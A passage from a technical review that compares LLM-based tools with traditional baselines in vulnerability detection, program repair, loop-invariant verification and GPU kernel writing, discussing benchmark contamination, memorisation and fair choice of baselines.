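| GPT-5.5 | 53.8 | 17.3 | 63.0 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 | 8.5 | 59.2 | 20 |
| Cppcheck | 6.4 | 0.4 | 12.0 | 11 |

In VulnLens, the tool Trad and colleagues developed, GPT-5.4 describes a function and a trained classifier decides whether it is vulnerable. When vulnerable functions become rare, the ranking of the four prompted LLMs reverses, and Cppcheck, a free static analyser that had looked very weak, performs roughly as well as most of them.

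These estimates are rough because there were only 260 benign functions. GPT-5.4's F1 could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 26%, and Cppcheck's depends on a single false alarm. The LLMs might flag fewer functions if the prompt included a note that vulnerabilities were rare. On the other hand, PrimeVul has been public since 2024, and the prompts included the name of the project and file, which might have helped an LLM recall a known flaw.

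On isolated functions, LLMs and classifiers based on code metrics still seem to perform about equally, although Trad and colleagues did not run a metrics classifier on their dataset. GPT-5.4 has probably reached the same level without any training on PrimeVul, a big improvement on GPT-4o's 5%. There is no good evidence that any LLM is clearly better than the metrics classifiers.

False alarms are the main obstacle. Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, tested six leading models on a different set of functions and found false positive rates of 10 to 50%. With vulnerable functions as rare as they are in PrimeVul, even a model that found every flaw but flagged 10% of benign functions would have an F1 of only 36%.

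### Agents and static analysers on whole projects

An agent that can open other files can check what a function's callers do. It also has to locate the flaw, which a classifier based on code metrics can't do, so the natural baseline is a static analyser. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of tool on 265 known vulnerabilities in real C, C++ and Java projects. Two general coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, worked without internet access. The best-known of the four static analysers was CodeQL, which searches code with database-style queries. For each analyser, the researchers selected the rules that matched the types of flaw in the test.

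| | C/C++ flaws found (of 110) | Java flaws found (of 155) | Warnings that matched a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 66 | 99 | 46% |
| Claude Code | 65 | 127 | 31% |
| CodeQL | 15 | 22 | 3% |
| SpotBugs | Java only | 23 | 2% |
| Semgrep | 0 | 7 (of 105) | 0.3% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | 0 | C/C++ only | 0% |

The agents easily outperformed CodeQL, but not all LLM tools did. RepoAudit and KNighter, two specialised LLM tools for C and C++, found fewer vulnerabilities than CodeQL when they used GPT-5.4. RepoAudit found two and KNighter found none. The vulnerabilities in the test had already been published, so the models might have seen some of them in training.

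CodeQL was a weaker baseline than it could have been. Large projects often have their own functions for reserving and releasing memory, and CodeQL can't detect a leak if it doesn't recognise them. Li and colleagues repeated the test on 50 memory leaks after supplying a list of these functions. CodeQL went from 3 leaks to 28, Codex from 34 to 45 and Claude Code from 40 to 48. Codex's original advantage over CodeQL therefore splits as follows:

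34 / 3 = (34 / 28) × (28 / 3), or 11.3 ≈ 1.2 × 9.3

Most of the elevenfold gain disappears when CodeQL has the list of functions, though Codex still found 1.6 times as many leaks. Dismissing the gain for that reason would be a little unfair, because Codex worked out many of the functions itself, while someone has to write the list for CodeQL.

An LLM can also do that preparation for a static analyser. IRIS uses an LLM to identify the relevant functions in a Java project and passes them to CodeQL. With GPT-4, it found 43 of 105 flaws, compared with 17 for CodeQL alone, although a slightly smaller share of its warnings was correct. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses CodeQL to collect context for a small reasoning model, and reports that the combination outperformed CodeQL on five projects.

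Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 projects and modules, most of them newer than the LLMs' training data. Nobody knew in advance which flaws these versions contained, so the researchers had Codex judge a sample of the warnings, including those it had produced itself. They checked 621 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 94%.

In the C and C++ code, Codex raised 22 warnings, of which 20 were real by this measure. Claude Code raised 54, of which 14 were real. CodeQL raised thousands. In the sample of these that was checked, 86% were false and 102 were real. In the Java code, CodeQL raised 23 real warnings and Codex raised 15. Most of CodeQL's real warnings in C and C++ concerned unchecked pointers in one project, so the total may exaggerate its usefulness. Codex would waste much less of a developer's time than CodeQL, but its false alarm rate is low partly because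 it reports very little.

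## Program repair compared with templates and search

Program repair tools try to fix bugs that have already been found. A traditional tool takes a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, and looks for a patch, a small change to the code that makes every test pass. Researchers have compared LLMs with these tools mainly on Defects4J, a benchmark whose fixes have been public for years. The LLMs' lead there is large, and most of it seems to be real. Researchers have hardly compared LLMs with non-LLM tools on the newer benchmarks that now dominate the field.

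### Search, templates, constraints and LLMs

Most traditional tools first estimate where the bug is. A statement is suspicious if the failing tests run it and most passing tests don't. The tool then tries changes at the most suspicious statements and runs the tests after each change.

GenProg, an early search-based tool, deletes statements or inserts copies of statements from elsewhere in the program. It keeps the versions that pass more tests and edits them further, much as EvoSuite does with test cases.

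Template-based tools apply edits that programmers often make. TBar, a tool for Java, has 35 fix patterns that Liu, Koyuncu and colleagues (2019) collected from earlier research. One pattern adds a check that a variable isn't empty before the program uses it, and another replaces one comparison operator with another. When a pattern needs a different variable or other code, TBar looks for it in the same file. Its developers intended it as a baseline, so that new tools would have to do better than simply applying known patterns.

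Constraint-based tools calculate what values a faulty expression should have produced and then build an expression that produces them. Suppose a shop gives a discount from age 65, but its program checks for "age > 65". A test with a 65-year-old customer fails, while tests with customers aged 40 and 70 pass. The tool needs a condition that is true for 65 and 70 and false for 40. It might find "age ≥ 65", but "age > 50" would also pass all three tests.

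An LLM proposes a patch by predicting the correct code. In one common set-up, researchers delete the faulty lines and the LLM fills the gap. In another, the LLM reads the whole function and a few examples of other fixes, then writes a corrected version. The researchers usually generate many candidates and run the tests on each, as a traditional tool would. The LLM isn't limited to a list of patterns, and it can use knowledge from outside the program, such as a more accurate formula for a statistical test.

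### Plausible and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes all the tests and correct if it fixes the bug. In the shop example, "age > 50" is plausible but incorrect. Researchers usually judge correctness by reading each plausible patch and deciding whether it does the same thing as the developer's fix.

Early results looked much worse once researchers made this distinction. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, describe how Qi and colleagues rechecked GenProg's patches. Some patches failed the tests they had supposedly passed, and others passed but broke features of the program. In the tests for PHP, a programming language, the patched program was even used to help check its own results. Early Java tools also produced many incorrect patches. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), three of them produced patches for 47 of 224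 Defects4J bugs, but most of the patches were incorrect.

Papers still define a fix differently. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, found that some papers count any patch that passes the tests, while others require it to be equivalent to the developer's patch. A tool can therefore seem to fix more bugs than a baseline just because its paper used a looser definition.

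### From TBar to Codex

TBar correctly fixed 43 of the 395 bugs in version 1.2 of Defects4J, compared with 34 for the previous best tool. When its developers gave it the locations of the faulty statements, it fixed 74, or 72% more. Comparing two tools is therefore misleading if only one is given the locations. Renzullo and colleagues found that neural repair tools usually start with the exact location, while most older tools have to find it, so comparisons between the two groups run this risk.

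Xia, Wei and Zhang (2022), in *Practical Program Repair in the Era of Large Pre-trained Language Models*, avoided this problem by using baseline scores from experiments that gave the tools the bug's location. They tested nine language models, including Codex, the OpenAI code model that preceded the coding agent of the same name. The table shows how many bugs six of the tools correctly fixed.

| | Type of tool | Version 1.2 (255 single-function bugs) | Version 2.0 (78 single-line bugs) |
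|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | LLM | 99 | 45 |
| AlphaRepair | CodeBERT with simple templates | 67 | 35 |
| Recoder | Neural network trained on past fixes | 61 | 11 |
| TBar | Templates | 54 | 8 |
| InCoder | LLM | 37 | 21 |
| GPT-NeoX | LLM | 34 | 24 |

On version 1.2, Codex fixed 83% more bugs than TBar. Recoder was the best of the listed baselines without a pre-trained language model, and against it the gain is 62%:

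99 / 54 = (99 / 61) × (61 / 54), or 1.83 ≈ 1.62 × 1.13

So most of the gain remains when the baseline is stronger. But Codex was the only one of the nine models to beat TBar on these bugs, so a researcher in 2022 could have found that LLMs were better or worse than templates depending on which LLM they chose.

The time limits were reasonably fair. Each LLM took at most 2.5 hours per bug to generate patches, while earlier tools typically had five hours and TBar had three. The number of attempts is harder to compare. Codex's score combines up to 600 patches per bug, 200 from each of three ways of prompting it, while some of the neural baselines generated up to 5,000. No single way of prompting Codex fixed more than 63 bugs, so much of its lead over TBar came from combining the three. But Codex fixed 63 when it was given the whole function and not told which line was faulty, so it had less help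 than TBar.

InCoder fixed 37 bugs across all of version 1.2 with 200 attempts per bug and 64 with 2,000. Adding repair templates to the 2,000 attempts raised the total to 78. Xia and colleagues list TBar at 68, a figure they took from earlier work, but TBar's own paper gives 74. Xia and colleagues left out four outdated bugs, which can explain at most four of the six-bug difference. InCoder with templates therefore leads TBar by either ten bugs or about four, depending on which figure is right.

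TBar did much worse on version 2.0, where all nine language models beat it. Its own paper covers only version 1.2, so another team must have run it on the newer bugs and could have missed a set-up problem. But a real decline would not be surprising. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (2019) tested 11 traditional tools on 2,141 bugs and found that all of them did significantly better on Defects4J than on four other benchmarks. This may be because their developers had debugged and tuned them on Defects4J, in which case familiarity with the benchmark helps traditional tools too.

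### How much could the LLMs have remembered?

The most recent fix in Defects4J dates from July 2019, according to *Test Case Generation from Bug Reports via Large Language Models* (2025), so the training data of an LLM trained after that could include every fix in the benchmark.

Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, measured memorization by giving models the start of a passage from a repaired file and checking whether they predicted the next five tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly. CodeGen-Multi, an older model, did so 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more than on new projects. In one case it reproduced the rest of a fix word for word, including the programmer's comments.

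Newer models showed much less sign of memorisation. The researchers also measured each model's negative log-likelihood on the code, which is lower when the model predicts the code more easily. CodeGen-Multi's score was 3.8 times as high on GitBug-Java, the collection of bugs from 2023, as on Defects4J. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the ratio was only 1.27. These tests can miss memorised code because a single extra line break counts as a wrong answer.

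Xia and colleagues checked for memorisation in those of their models whose training data was public, which had fixed 128 bugs between them. For 48 of these bugs, the only correct patch they produced was identical to the developer's, and 20 of those patches were in the training data. If Codex recalled its fixes at the same rate, excluding them would remove about 15 of its 99 fixes, and it would still lead Recoder by 84 to 61. Memorisation would have to account for 38 of Codex's fixes to erase the lead. This seems unlikely but not impossible, since Codex's training data was secret and an LLM can reproduce the idea of a memorised fix in different code.

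*ASAD* (2026) argues that memorisation can't explain its results because its best score on Defects4J was 32.5%, when a model that had memorised the answers should fix nearly every bug. That score only rules out complete memorisation, since a model that had memorised a tenth of the fixes would still have an inflated score.

### Bugs from after the training data

A better test uses bugs that developers fixed after the LLM's training data ended. RWB, a benchmark described in *Repair Ingredients Are All You Need* (2025), has one set of 44 bugs for GPT-3.5 and another of 29 for the model DeepSeek-Coder. *DynaFix* (2025) reports that its tool fixed 23 of the 44 and 17 of the 29. The two competing tools it names, which also use LLMs, fixed 19 and 20 of the first set and 10 and 12 of the second.

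Success rates of 40 to 60% can't be due to memorization of the fixes. They are well above TBar's 21% on single-function bugs in Defects4J, but the bugs are different, and nobody seems to have run TBar on these sets. The projects themselves may have been in the training data, which would help an LLM with names and coding style. A programmer using an LLM on a well-known project would have that advantage too.

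GitBug-Java also uses recent bugs to avoid contamination, but newer LLMs may have seen those 2023 fixes in training. Such a benchmark can protect against contamination for only a year or two.

Another way to reduce the risk is to alter the old bugs. *CausalRepair* (2026) tested an LLM-based tool on Defects4J-Trans, which rewrites the Defects4J programs without changing what they do. The tool fixed 289 bugs, including 144 from version 1.2. The rewriting makes it less likely that the LLM copied fixes word for word, though it could still have memorized how a particular bug worked.

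Bugs new enough to test LLMs without contamination are now scarce. *BRIEF* (2026) still uses Defects4J as its main benchmark, and checks for contamination with 41 Java bugs that appeared after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of its two LLMs. No collection of Java bugs was new enough to do the same for the other, GPT-6-Luna.

### Whole repositories without a traditional baseline

Much of the research has moved to SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects. For each task, a tool receives a whole project and a written description of a problem, and must produce a patch. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) examined 212 entries on two of SWE-bench's public leaderboards. By September 2025, the best entry had solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks checked by people.

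No tool without an LLM seems to have a published SWE-bench score. Papers compare their tools with other LLM tools instead. For example, *RepoRepair* (2026) compares the bugs its tool fixed on one version of the benchmark with those fixed by four other LLM tools, including SWE-agent and Agentless Lite.

The omission has a practical reason. GenProg and TBar need a failing test to locate the bug and test their patches, and SWE-bench doesn't give the tool one. TBar also works only on Java. Some versions of the benchmark include Java projects, but a template tool still couldn't use the written description of the issue, and many fixes would be too large for its patterns.

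Researchers could give a traditional tool the hidden tests that SWE-bench uses for scoring, but the tool could then keep trying patches until one passed. SWE-bench counts a task as solved when the patch passes those tests, so its scores measure plausible patches rather than correct ones. It would be fairer to have an LLM write a failing test from the task description and give that test to both a template tool and an LLM. This would show how much the LLM adds when writing the patch, although it wouldn't be a comparison with a system that uses no LLM.

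SWE-bench also has a contamination problem. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) gave LLMs a task's identifier and small parts of its description, without the code. Every model tested recalled relevant details for more than 65% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and part of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on this benchmark because of contamination, and that Anthropic removes tasks that show signs of memorisation.

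An LLM that can recall a fix might also have been able to solve the task without recalling it. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much recall affects scores. They looked for signs that a project was in an LLM's training data and checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when training ended. When they removed the tasks that met both conditions, the success rates of the ten leading entries fell by more than 20% in relative terms on medium-difficulty tasks. The drop shrank from 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, which suggests that newer models depend less on memory. The remaining tasks might also differ in difficulty from the removed ones, since developers later rewrote the fixes for many of them.

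*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compared models' scores on 89 coding tasks and on slightly modified versions of them. Two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, scored 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on the modified tasks. The changes could have made some tasks harder, but drops this large are a good reason not to assume that contamination is disappearing.

### Is the lead too large for the baseline to matter?

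A good LLM tool probably fixes more Java bugs than TBar. *CausalRepair*'s tool fixed 144 bugs on the rewritten version 1.2, almost twice the 74 that TBar fixed on the original when given the exact location. The results on bugs that postdate the training data make it hard to attribute such a lead to memorization, and tuning TBar's 35 patterns seems unlikely to close it.

A template baseline would still show which fixes needed an LLM. Given the bug locations, TBar fixed 74 bugs, or 19% of Defects4J version 1.2, using only known patterns. If a new LLM tool mostly fixes the same bugs, a company might prefer the cheaper template tool for them.

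It is less clear whether templates still help LLMs. In 2022, they helped InCoder fix 14 more bugs with the same number of attempts, but there doesn't seem to be a similar test with a current model. Hand-written rules can still help in other ways. The tool in *DebugRepair* (2026) has an LLM add print statements to a program to show what happens as it runs, with fixed rules as a fallback. The tool did worse without the rules.

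The choice of baseline matters more when the competitors are all LLM tools, because the gaps between them are small. *RepoRepair* claims the best result on a version of SWE-bench that includes images, with 37.1% against 36.0% for the next tool. Bjarnason and colleagues saw differences larger than this between identically configured runs of the same agent. A useful baseline would be a plain prompt to the LLM that the new tool uses, or an existing agent using that LLM.

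The lead may also be smaller outside Java and Python. In *Defects4C* (2025), the best LLMs fixed 27 of 248 bugs in C and C++ programs and only 7 of 102 security vulnerabilities, even though most models had up to ten attempts at each. Current models would probably do better, but a specialised tool without an LLM could plausibly beat 7 out of 102.

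## Loop invariants compared with an automatic verifier

A patch that passes every test can still be wrong, because tests cover only some possible inputs. A program verifier tries to prove that a program behaves correctly on all of them. If the program has a loop, the proof usually needs a loop invariant, a statement about the variables that is true at the start of every pass through the loop.

Several research teams have used LLMs to suggest invariants. The obvious non-LLM baseline is Ultimate Automizer (UAutomizer), a verifier that finds its own invariants and was the overall winner of the 2023 software verification competition, SV-COMP. On the benchmarks of two well-known LLM tools, UAutomizer solved at least as many problems as each tool did. On a third benchmark it solved none, because that benchmark contains only problems UAutomizer had already failed to solve.

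### Three conditions

Suppose a program moves coins from one jar to another, one at a time. The first jar starts with n coins and the second is empty.

```
x = n;  y = 0;
while (x > 0) { x = x - 1;  y = y + 1; }
assert(y == n);
```

The last line is the assertion, the claim to prove. It states that the second jar ends up with all n coins. Running the program with five coins shows only that the claim holds for five. A proof for any number can use the invariant x + y = n, which means that the total number of coins never changes. Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, use nearly the same program to illustrate the three conditions an invariant must meet:

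- It is true before the loop starts. Here x = n and y = 0, so x + y = n.
- Each pass keeps it true. A pass takes one from x and adds one to y, so the sum stays the same.
- It proves the assertion when the loop ends. The loop stops when x = 0, which leaves y = n.

A statement can be true throughout the loop and still be no use. "y ≥ 0" is always true, but it doesn't show how many coins end up in the second jar. "y ≤ n" is also always true, but it fails the condition about each pass, because "y ≤ n" and "x > 0" allow y = n, and another pass would then make y greater than n.

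A constraint solver can often check a candidate against these conditions quickly. Finding a suitable candidate is much harder, because there are infinitely many possible statements and no algorithm can find a suitable one for every program. This combination of hard search and quick checking makes the task attractive for LLMs. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it can't lead to a false proof because the solver will reject it.

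### How UAutomizer finds invariants

UAutomizer picks a path through the program that would break the assertion, such as going round the loop once and stopping with y different from n. If a constraint solver shows that the path is impossible, UAutomizer extracts a reason and rules out other paths that are impossible for the same reason. It continues until it finds a real bug or no paths remain. A general reason, such as x + y = n, can rule out loops of any length, but if the reason fits only one pass, such as "x = n − 1 and y = 1", UAutomizer still has to rule out the path with two passes, then three, and may run out of time.

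*Not All Invariants Are Equal* (Pinto, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an invariant that is correct but clumsy. In the program, x starts at 0 and rises by 3 on each pass, while y starts at 100 and falls by 5. UAutomizer's invariant listed 21 cases. An LLM reduced it to 5x + 3y = 300, which made the proof twice as fast.

Methods like UAutomizer's also tend to build invariants from the numbers and operators that already appear in the program. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) describes a loop that starts x at 0 and keeps adding 4, with the assertion that x never equals 30. The natural invariant is that x is always divisible by 4, but the program contains no division or remainder operator. GPT-4 consistently suggested this invariant. In the competition, UAutomizer and 18 of the other 23 tools failed on a similar problem. The remaining five solved it, so some traditional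 verifiers can solve problems that UAutomizer can't.

### Loopy and LaM4Inv

Kamath and colleagues' tool, Loopy, asks GPT-4 for invariants up to 15 times. It pools the suggestions and discards the ones that fail until the rest form a proof or too few are left. The verifier Frama-C checks the invariants but does not look for them in this set-up. GPT-4 supplied a complete set of invariants in a single answer for 293 of 469 C programs with one loop each. Pooling raised this to 383, and using some of the 15 attempts to correct earlier suggestions raised it to 398.

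UAutomizer solved 430 of the same programs with a limit of 300 seconds per program. Loopy solved 31 that UAutomizer did not, including a version of the coin program. Both tools therefore solved 367, UAutomizer alone solved 63, and neither solved the remaining 8.

Kamath and colleagues report these numbers plainly, but they conclude that an LLM with this kind of filtering can "out-perform state-of-the-art symbolic verifiers on multiple benchmarks". They use "benchmark" to mean a single program, so the claim is true of the 31 programs, but a reader who takes the word to mean a set of programs, as is usual, would think Loopy did better overall. A better argument for the LLM is that running both tools would solve 461 programs, 7% more than UAutomizer alone.

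*Quokka* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) later compared UAutomizer with three LLM tools, Loopy, LaM4Inv and LEMUR (Wu and colleagues), on the tools' own benchmarks. LaM4Inv collects fragments of invariants from an LLM, filters them with the verifier ESBMC and reassembles them. LEMUR prompts an LLM for intermediate claims that would make the proof easier, and a verifier then tries to prove each claim.

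| | Programs | Solved in 10 seconds | In 100 seconds | In 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv | 316 | 144 | 286 | 299 |
| UAutomizer | 316 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy | 469 | 0 | 133 | 403 |
| UAutomizer | 469 | 372 | 403 | 413 |
| LEMUR | 47 | 2 | 8 | 19 |
| UAutomizer | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Wei and colleagues write that UAutomizer consistently solves more problems than LaM4Inv and Loopy. But LaM4Inv catches up at ten minutes, although UAutomizer had solved its 299 problems within ten seconds.

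UAutomizer and Loopy solve a similar number of these programs if they have ten minutes, but UAutomizer is far quicker. UAutomizer's final lead of 10 programs is uncertain because its own results differed by more than that between two runs. With a limit of 300 seconds, it solved 411 programs in the re-run and 430 in Loopy's paper. That difference of 19 probably comes from the version, settings or hardware.

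How much an LLM appears to add depends on the verifier it is compared with. Wu and colleagues tested LEMUR on 133 short programs, where ESBMC solved 68 alone and 107 with GPT-4's help, a gain of 57%. They did not report UAutomizer's score on this set. However, UAutomizer solved about nine in ten of Loopy's 469 programs, some of which come from the same source as LEMUR's, so ESBMC may have been a weak baseline.

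### Why UAutomizer scored zero

For a harder test, Wu and colleagues picked 47 short SV-COMP problems that neither ESBMC nor UAutomizer could solve within 10 minutes, then gave every tool 15 minutes. LEMUR with GPT-4 solved 25, while UAutomizer and ESBMC each solved one because of the extra time. Wei and colleagues set the limit back to 10 minutes, so UAutomizer was almost certain to score zero, since the problems had been selected as ones it couldn't solve in that time.

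LEMUR's score still shows that an LLM can help with problems that two good verifiers failed to solve. The ratio between LEMUR's score and UAutomizer's is uninformative, because the benchmark was built from problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve.

Wei and colleagues checked whether LEMUR's success depended on those 47 problems. They randomly sampled 50 problems that UAutomizer had failed to solve in ten minutes, and LEMUR solved 12 (24%). This rate allows a rough estimate of LEMUR's gain on Loopy's 469 programs, a benchmark not limited to problems UAutomizer fails on. UAutomizer failed on 56 of them in the re-run. If LEMUR solved 24% of those 56, running it after UAutomizer would raise the total from 413 to about 426, a gain of 3%. LEMUR might do better on Loopy's simple programs, as Loopy itself did, but its advantage would still be far smaller than 25 to 1.

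### Quokka's benchmark has the opposite bias

Quokka is simpler than the earlier tools. An LLM suggests one invariant, and UAutomizer checks in parallel whether the invariant is correct and whether the assertion holds if the invariant is assumed. If both checks succeed, the proof is complete.

Wei and colleagues evaluated Quokka on 866 SV-COMP problems. They focused on problems that UAutomizer could solve within 600 seconds, because measuring how much time an invariant saves requires knowing how long UAutomizer takes without one. With GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 21 problems that UAutomizer had not solved after 60 seconds, but only 1 when the limit was 500 seconds. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that LLMs struggle to find useful invariants for the hardest problems.

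Much of the fall would have happened however good the LLM was. At 500 seconds, the only extra problems Quokka can solve are those that take UAutomizer between 500 and 600 seconds. At 600 seconds, no such problems remain, so even a perfect LLM would score zero.

A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose that UAutomizer's times thin out steadily, with as many problems taking one to two minutes as two to four. Suppose also that Quokka always solves the same share of the problems that UAutomizer hasn't finished. If it solves 25 extra problems at 60 seconds, the expected number at a limit of *T* seconds is

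25 × ln(600 / *T*) / ln(600 / 60)

Quokka solved 25 problems within 60 seconds when GPT-5.2 made eight suggestions per problem instead of one. Wei and colleagues give results for that version at five time limits.

| Time limit | Extra problems solved | Expected from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 41 | 33 |
| 60 seconds | 25 | 25 (fixed) |
| 250 seconds | 7 | 10 |
| 350 seconds | 4 | 6 |
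| 500 seconds | 3 | 2 |
| 600 seconds | Not tested | 0 |

The model predicts nearly the whole decline even though it treats the LLM as equally good at easy and hard problems. For the version with one suggestion, it predicts about 2 extra problems solved at 500 seconds, where Quokka solved 1. The prediction depends on how UAutomizer's times are actually distributed. If the times were spread evenly between 60 and 600 seconds, the model would predict about 4, and LLMs doing worse on hard problems might then explain part of the decline. But a difference of three problems could easily be chance.

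Neither benchmark can show how much an LLM adds to UAutomizer overall, because LEMUR's excludes every problem UAutomizer can solve and Quokka's excludes those it can't. A more useful measure is the share of UAutomizer's failures that an LLM tool can solve, and four experiments give this figure.

| Problems UAutomizer failed to solve | LLM tool | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| From Loopy's single-loop programs | Loopy with GPT-4 | 31 of 39 |
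| LEMUR's short programs | Quokka with GPT-5.2 | 24 of 47 |
| Random sample by Wei and colleagues | LEMUR | 12 of 50 |
| Timeouts in a test by Pinto and colleagues | GPT-5.2, one suggestion | 2 or 3 of 20 |

The tools and time limits differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the two highest rates come from programs that average under 30 lines, while the programs in Quokka's benchmark average 53 lines and often have several loops, functions or arrays. Wei and colleagues suspect that LLMs struggle more with larger programs. They may well be right, but this comparison is better evidence for that than the fall from 21 to 1.

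### How much time an invariant saves

With one suggestion from GPT-5.2, Quokka proved 81 of the 866 problems at least 1.2 times as fast as UAutomizer alone, and 51 at least twice as fast. The corresponding counts for LEMUR were 39 and 22. On more than 90% of the problems, Quokka was therefore little or no faster than UAutomizer alone. GPT-5.2 took only about a second per suggestion, so waiting for it was not the main cause.

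Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases where a check had timed out. Only 7 of the suggested invariants were wrong. Another 19 repeated the assertion and 4 nearly did, which left UAutomizer with the same problem. Nine were too trivial to help, such as simple limits on a variable, and 5 were strong invariants that UAutomizer still couldn't use in time. In the remaining 6 cases, the assertion was false.

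Useless suggestions also make the total number of solved problems misleading. Quokka solved 710 of the 866 problems within 500 seconds, but a baseline that always suggests "1 = 1" would solve at least 709. That invariant is correct, and the other check is then just the original problem, so the baseline would solve everything that UAutomizer solves. UAutomizer solved all but one of Quokka's 710 problems within the same time limit.

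Asking GPT-5.2 for eight suggestions and keeping the one that led to the fastest proof raised the number of problems with a speed-up of at least 1.2 from 81 to 99. The number of extra problems rose from 21 to 25 at 60 seconds and from 1 to 3 at 500 seconds. Keeping the best of eight is legitimate here, unlike reporting only the best of several benchmark runs, because the user gets the fastest proof.

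Eight suggestions need 16 verifier runs at once, compared with one for UAutomizer alone. The runs seem to have slowed each other down. With a 60-second limit, the average time per problem was 26.6 seconds with eight suggestions and 22.2 with one. Going beyond eight brought no further benefit because the runs competed for memory and processor time. A fairer baseline would run several traditional verifiers side by side on the same hardware. Some of them would probably solve problems that UAutomizer can't, as five did with the x ≠ 30 problem.

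### From "no significant advantage" to "outperforms"

Wei and colleagues have changed how they present the comparison. Pinto and colleagues, who built on the first version of the paper, summarise it as finding that LLM-based verifiers are promising but "do not yet offer a significant advantage" over tools such as UAutomizer. The current version's main claim is that Quokka consistently outperforms earlier LLM-based verifiers, and the re-runs in which UAutomizer matched or beat two of those verifiers are in an appendix.

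The two statements are compatible because they compare LLM tools with different baselines. The current paper still measures Quokka's gains relative to UAutomizer, the non-LLM baseline. However, someone who reads only the abstract would learn that Quokka beats LEMUR, but not that UAutomizer had matched or beaten LaM4Inv and Loopy. The first version's conclusion about the number of problems solved still seems right for the 866 problems, although this benchmark could not have shown a large advantage at long time limits.

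### Replacing the verifier or speeding it up

Each of these tools still relies on a traditional program to check the LLM's suggestions, and in Quokka that program is UAutomizer itself. Adding the LLM makes some proofs faster and some new ones possible, so the practical choice is between UAutomizer alone and UAutomizer with an LLM.

Pinto and colleagues estimated the benefit of running both at once and accepting whichever proof finishes first. They used 123 problems from an earlier release of the Quokka benchmark, all of which took UAutomizer more than 15 seconds. UAutomizer averaged 193 seconds alone and 163.4 seconds with GPT-5.2, a 15% saving after counting the wait for the LLM. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on cleaned-up versions of UAutomizer's own invariants did just as well, at 162.9 seconds.

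GPT-5.2's invariants were correct for 72% of these problems but saved time on only 37%. Where they saved time, the proof was on average 10.7 times as fast. If those gains had been spread evenly over quick and slow problems, the average time would have fallen by about a third. It fell by less than half that, mainly because most of the problems that had timed out still timed out. The other 239 problems took UAutomizer about six seconds on average, so the invariants could save little time on them.

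This arrangement can't make a proof slower if there are spare processors, but it needs three verifier runs instead of one. It would suit someone with a few hard proofs better than someone with thousands of easy ones. Verifiers can also use the LLM's suggestions in their own proofs. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on the ESBMC verifier, describes a version in which an LLM proposes invariants, ESBMC checks them, and the valid ones strengthen the proof ESBMC was already attempting.

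## GPU kernels compared with correctly configured PyTorch

A GPU kernel that gives the right answers is judged only by how much faster it runs than the code it replaces. The usual baseline is PyTorch, a popular library for building neural networks, and one line of configuration can make PyTorch almost twice as fast across a whole class of problems. When researchers at Meta and Stanford added that line and checked the answers more thoroughly, the best LLM's average speed fell from 43% above PyTorch's to 12% below.

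A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Running a neural network means running a long series of kernels. One might multiply two matrices (tables of numbers), and the next might replace every negative number in the result with zero (ReLU). Most researchers write PyTorch code rather than kernels, and PyTorch picks a ready-made kernel for each operation, often from an NVIDIA library such as cuBLAS, which handles matrix multiplication. Writing a faster kernel can take experts weeks or months.

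### What KernelBench measures

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) has 250 problems that test whether LLMs can write GPU kernels. The LLM receives PyTorch code and writes a new version that uses its own kernels for some or all of the operations. Level 1 has 100 problems with a single operation each, Level 2 has 100 with a short chain of operations, and Level 3 has 50 that are complete neural networks.

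A program counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's on five random inputs. Its speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by its own, so 2x means twice as fast and 0.5x means half as fast. To average the speedups *s* over *n* problems, researchers usually take the geometric mean:

(s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)

For example, speedups of 2x and 0.5x have a geometric mean of 1x, which correctly shows no overall gain. Their ordinary mean is 1.25x.

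In early 2025, LLMs were poor at writing GPU kernels that beat PyTorch. With one attempt per problem, the best result at any level came from DeepSeek R1, whose kernels beat PyTorch's default mode on 36% of the Level 2 problems.

### Eager mode, torch.compile and TF32

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, executing each operation as soon as it reaches it. Every kernel reads its inputs from GPU memory and writes its results back. In a chain of simple operations, moving the data can take longer than the arithmetic.

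The function torch.compile reduces this waste by examining the code in advance and generating kernels that do several operations in one pass, which is called fusion. Fusion is also the main optimization that LLMs use on Level 2, so torch.compile is the natural non-LLM baseline there.

The third option is TF32. NVIDIA's GPUs since the A100 have Tensor Cores, which are circuits that multiply small matrices very quickly. PyTorch doesn't use them for ordinary 32-bit matrix multiplication unless the programmer adds this line:

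```
torch.set_float32_matmul_precision('high')
```

The GPU then rounds each number to 19 bits before multiplying. This makes large multiplications up to eight times as fast, with little effect on the accuracy of most neural networks.

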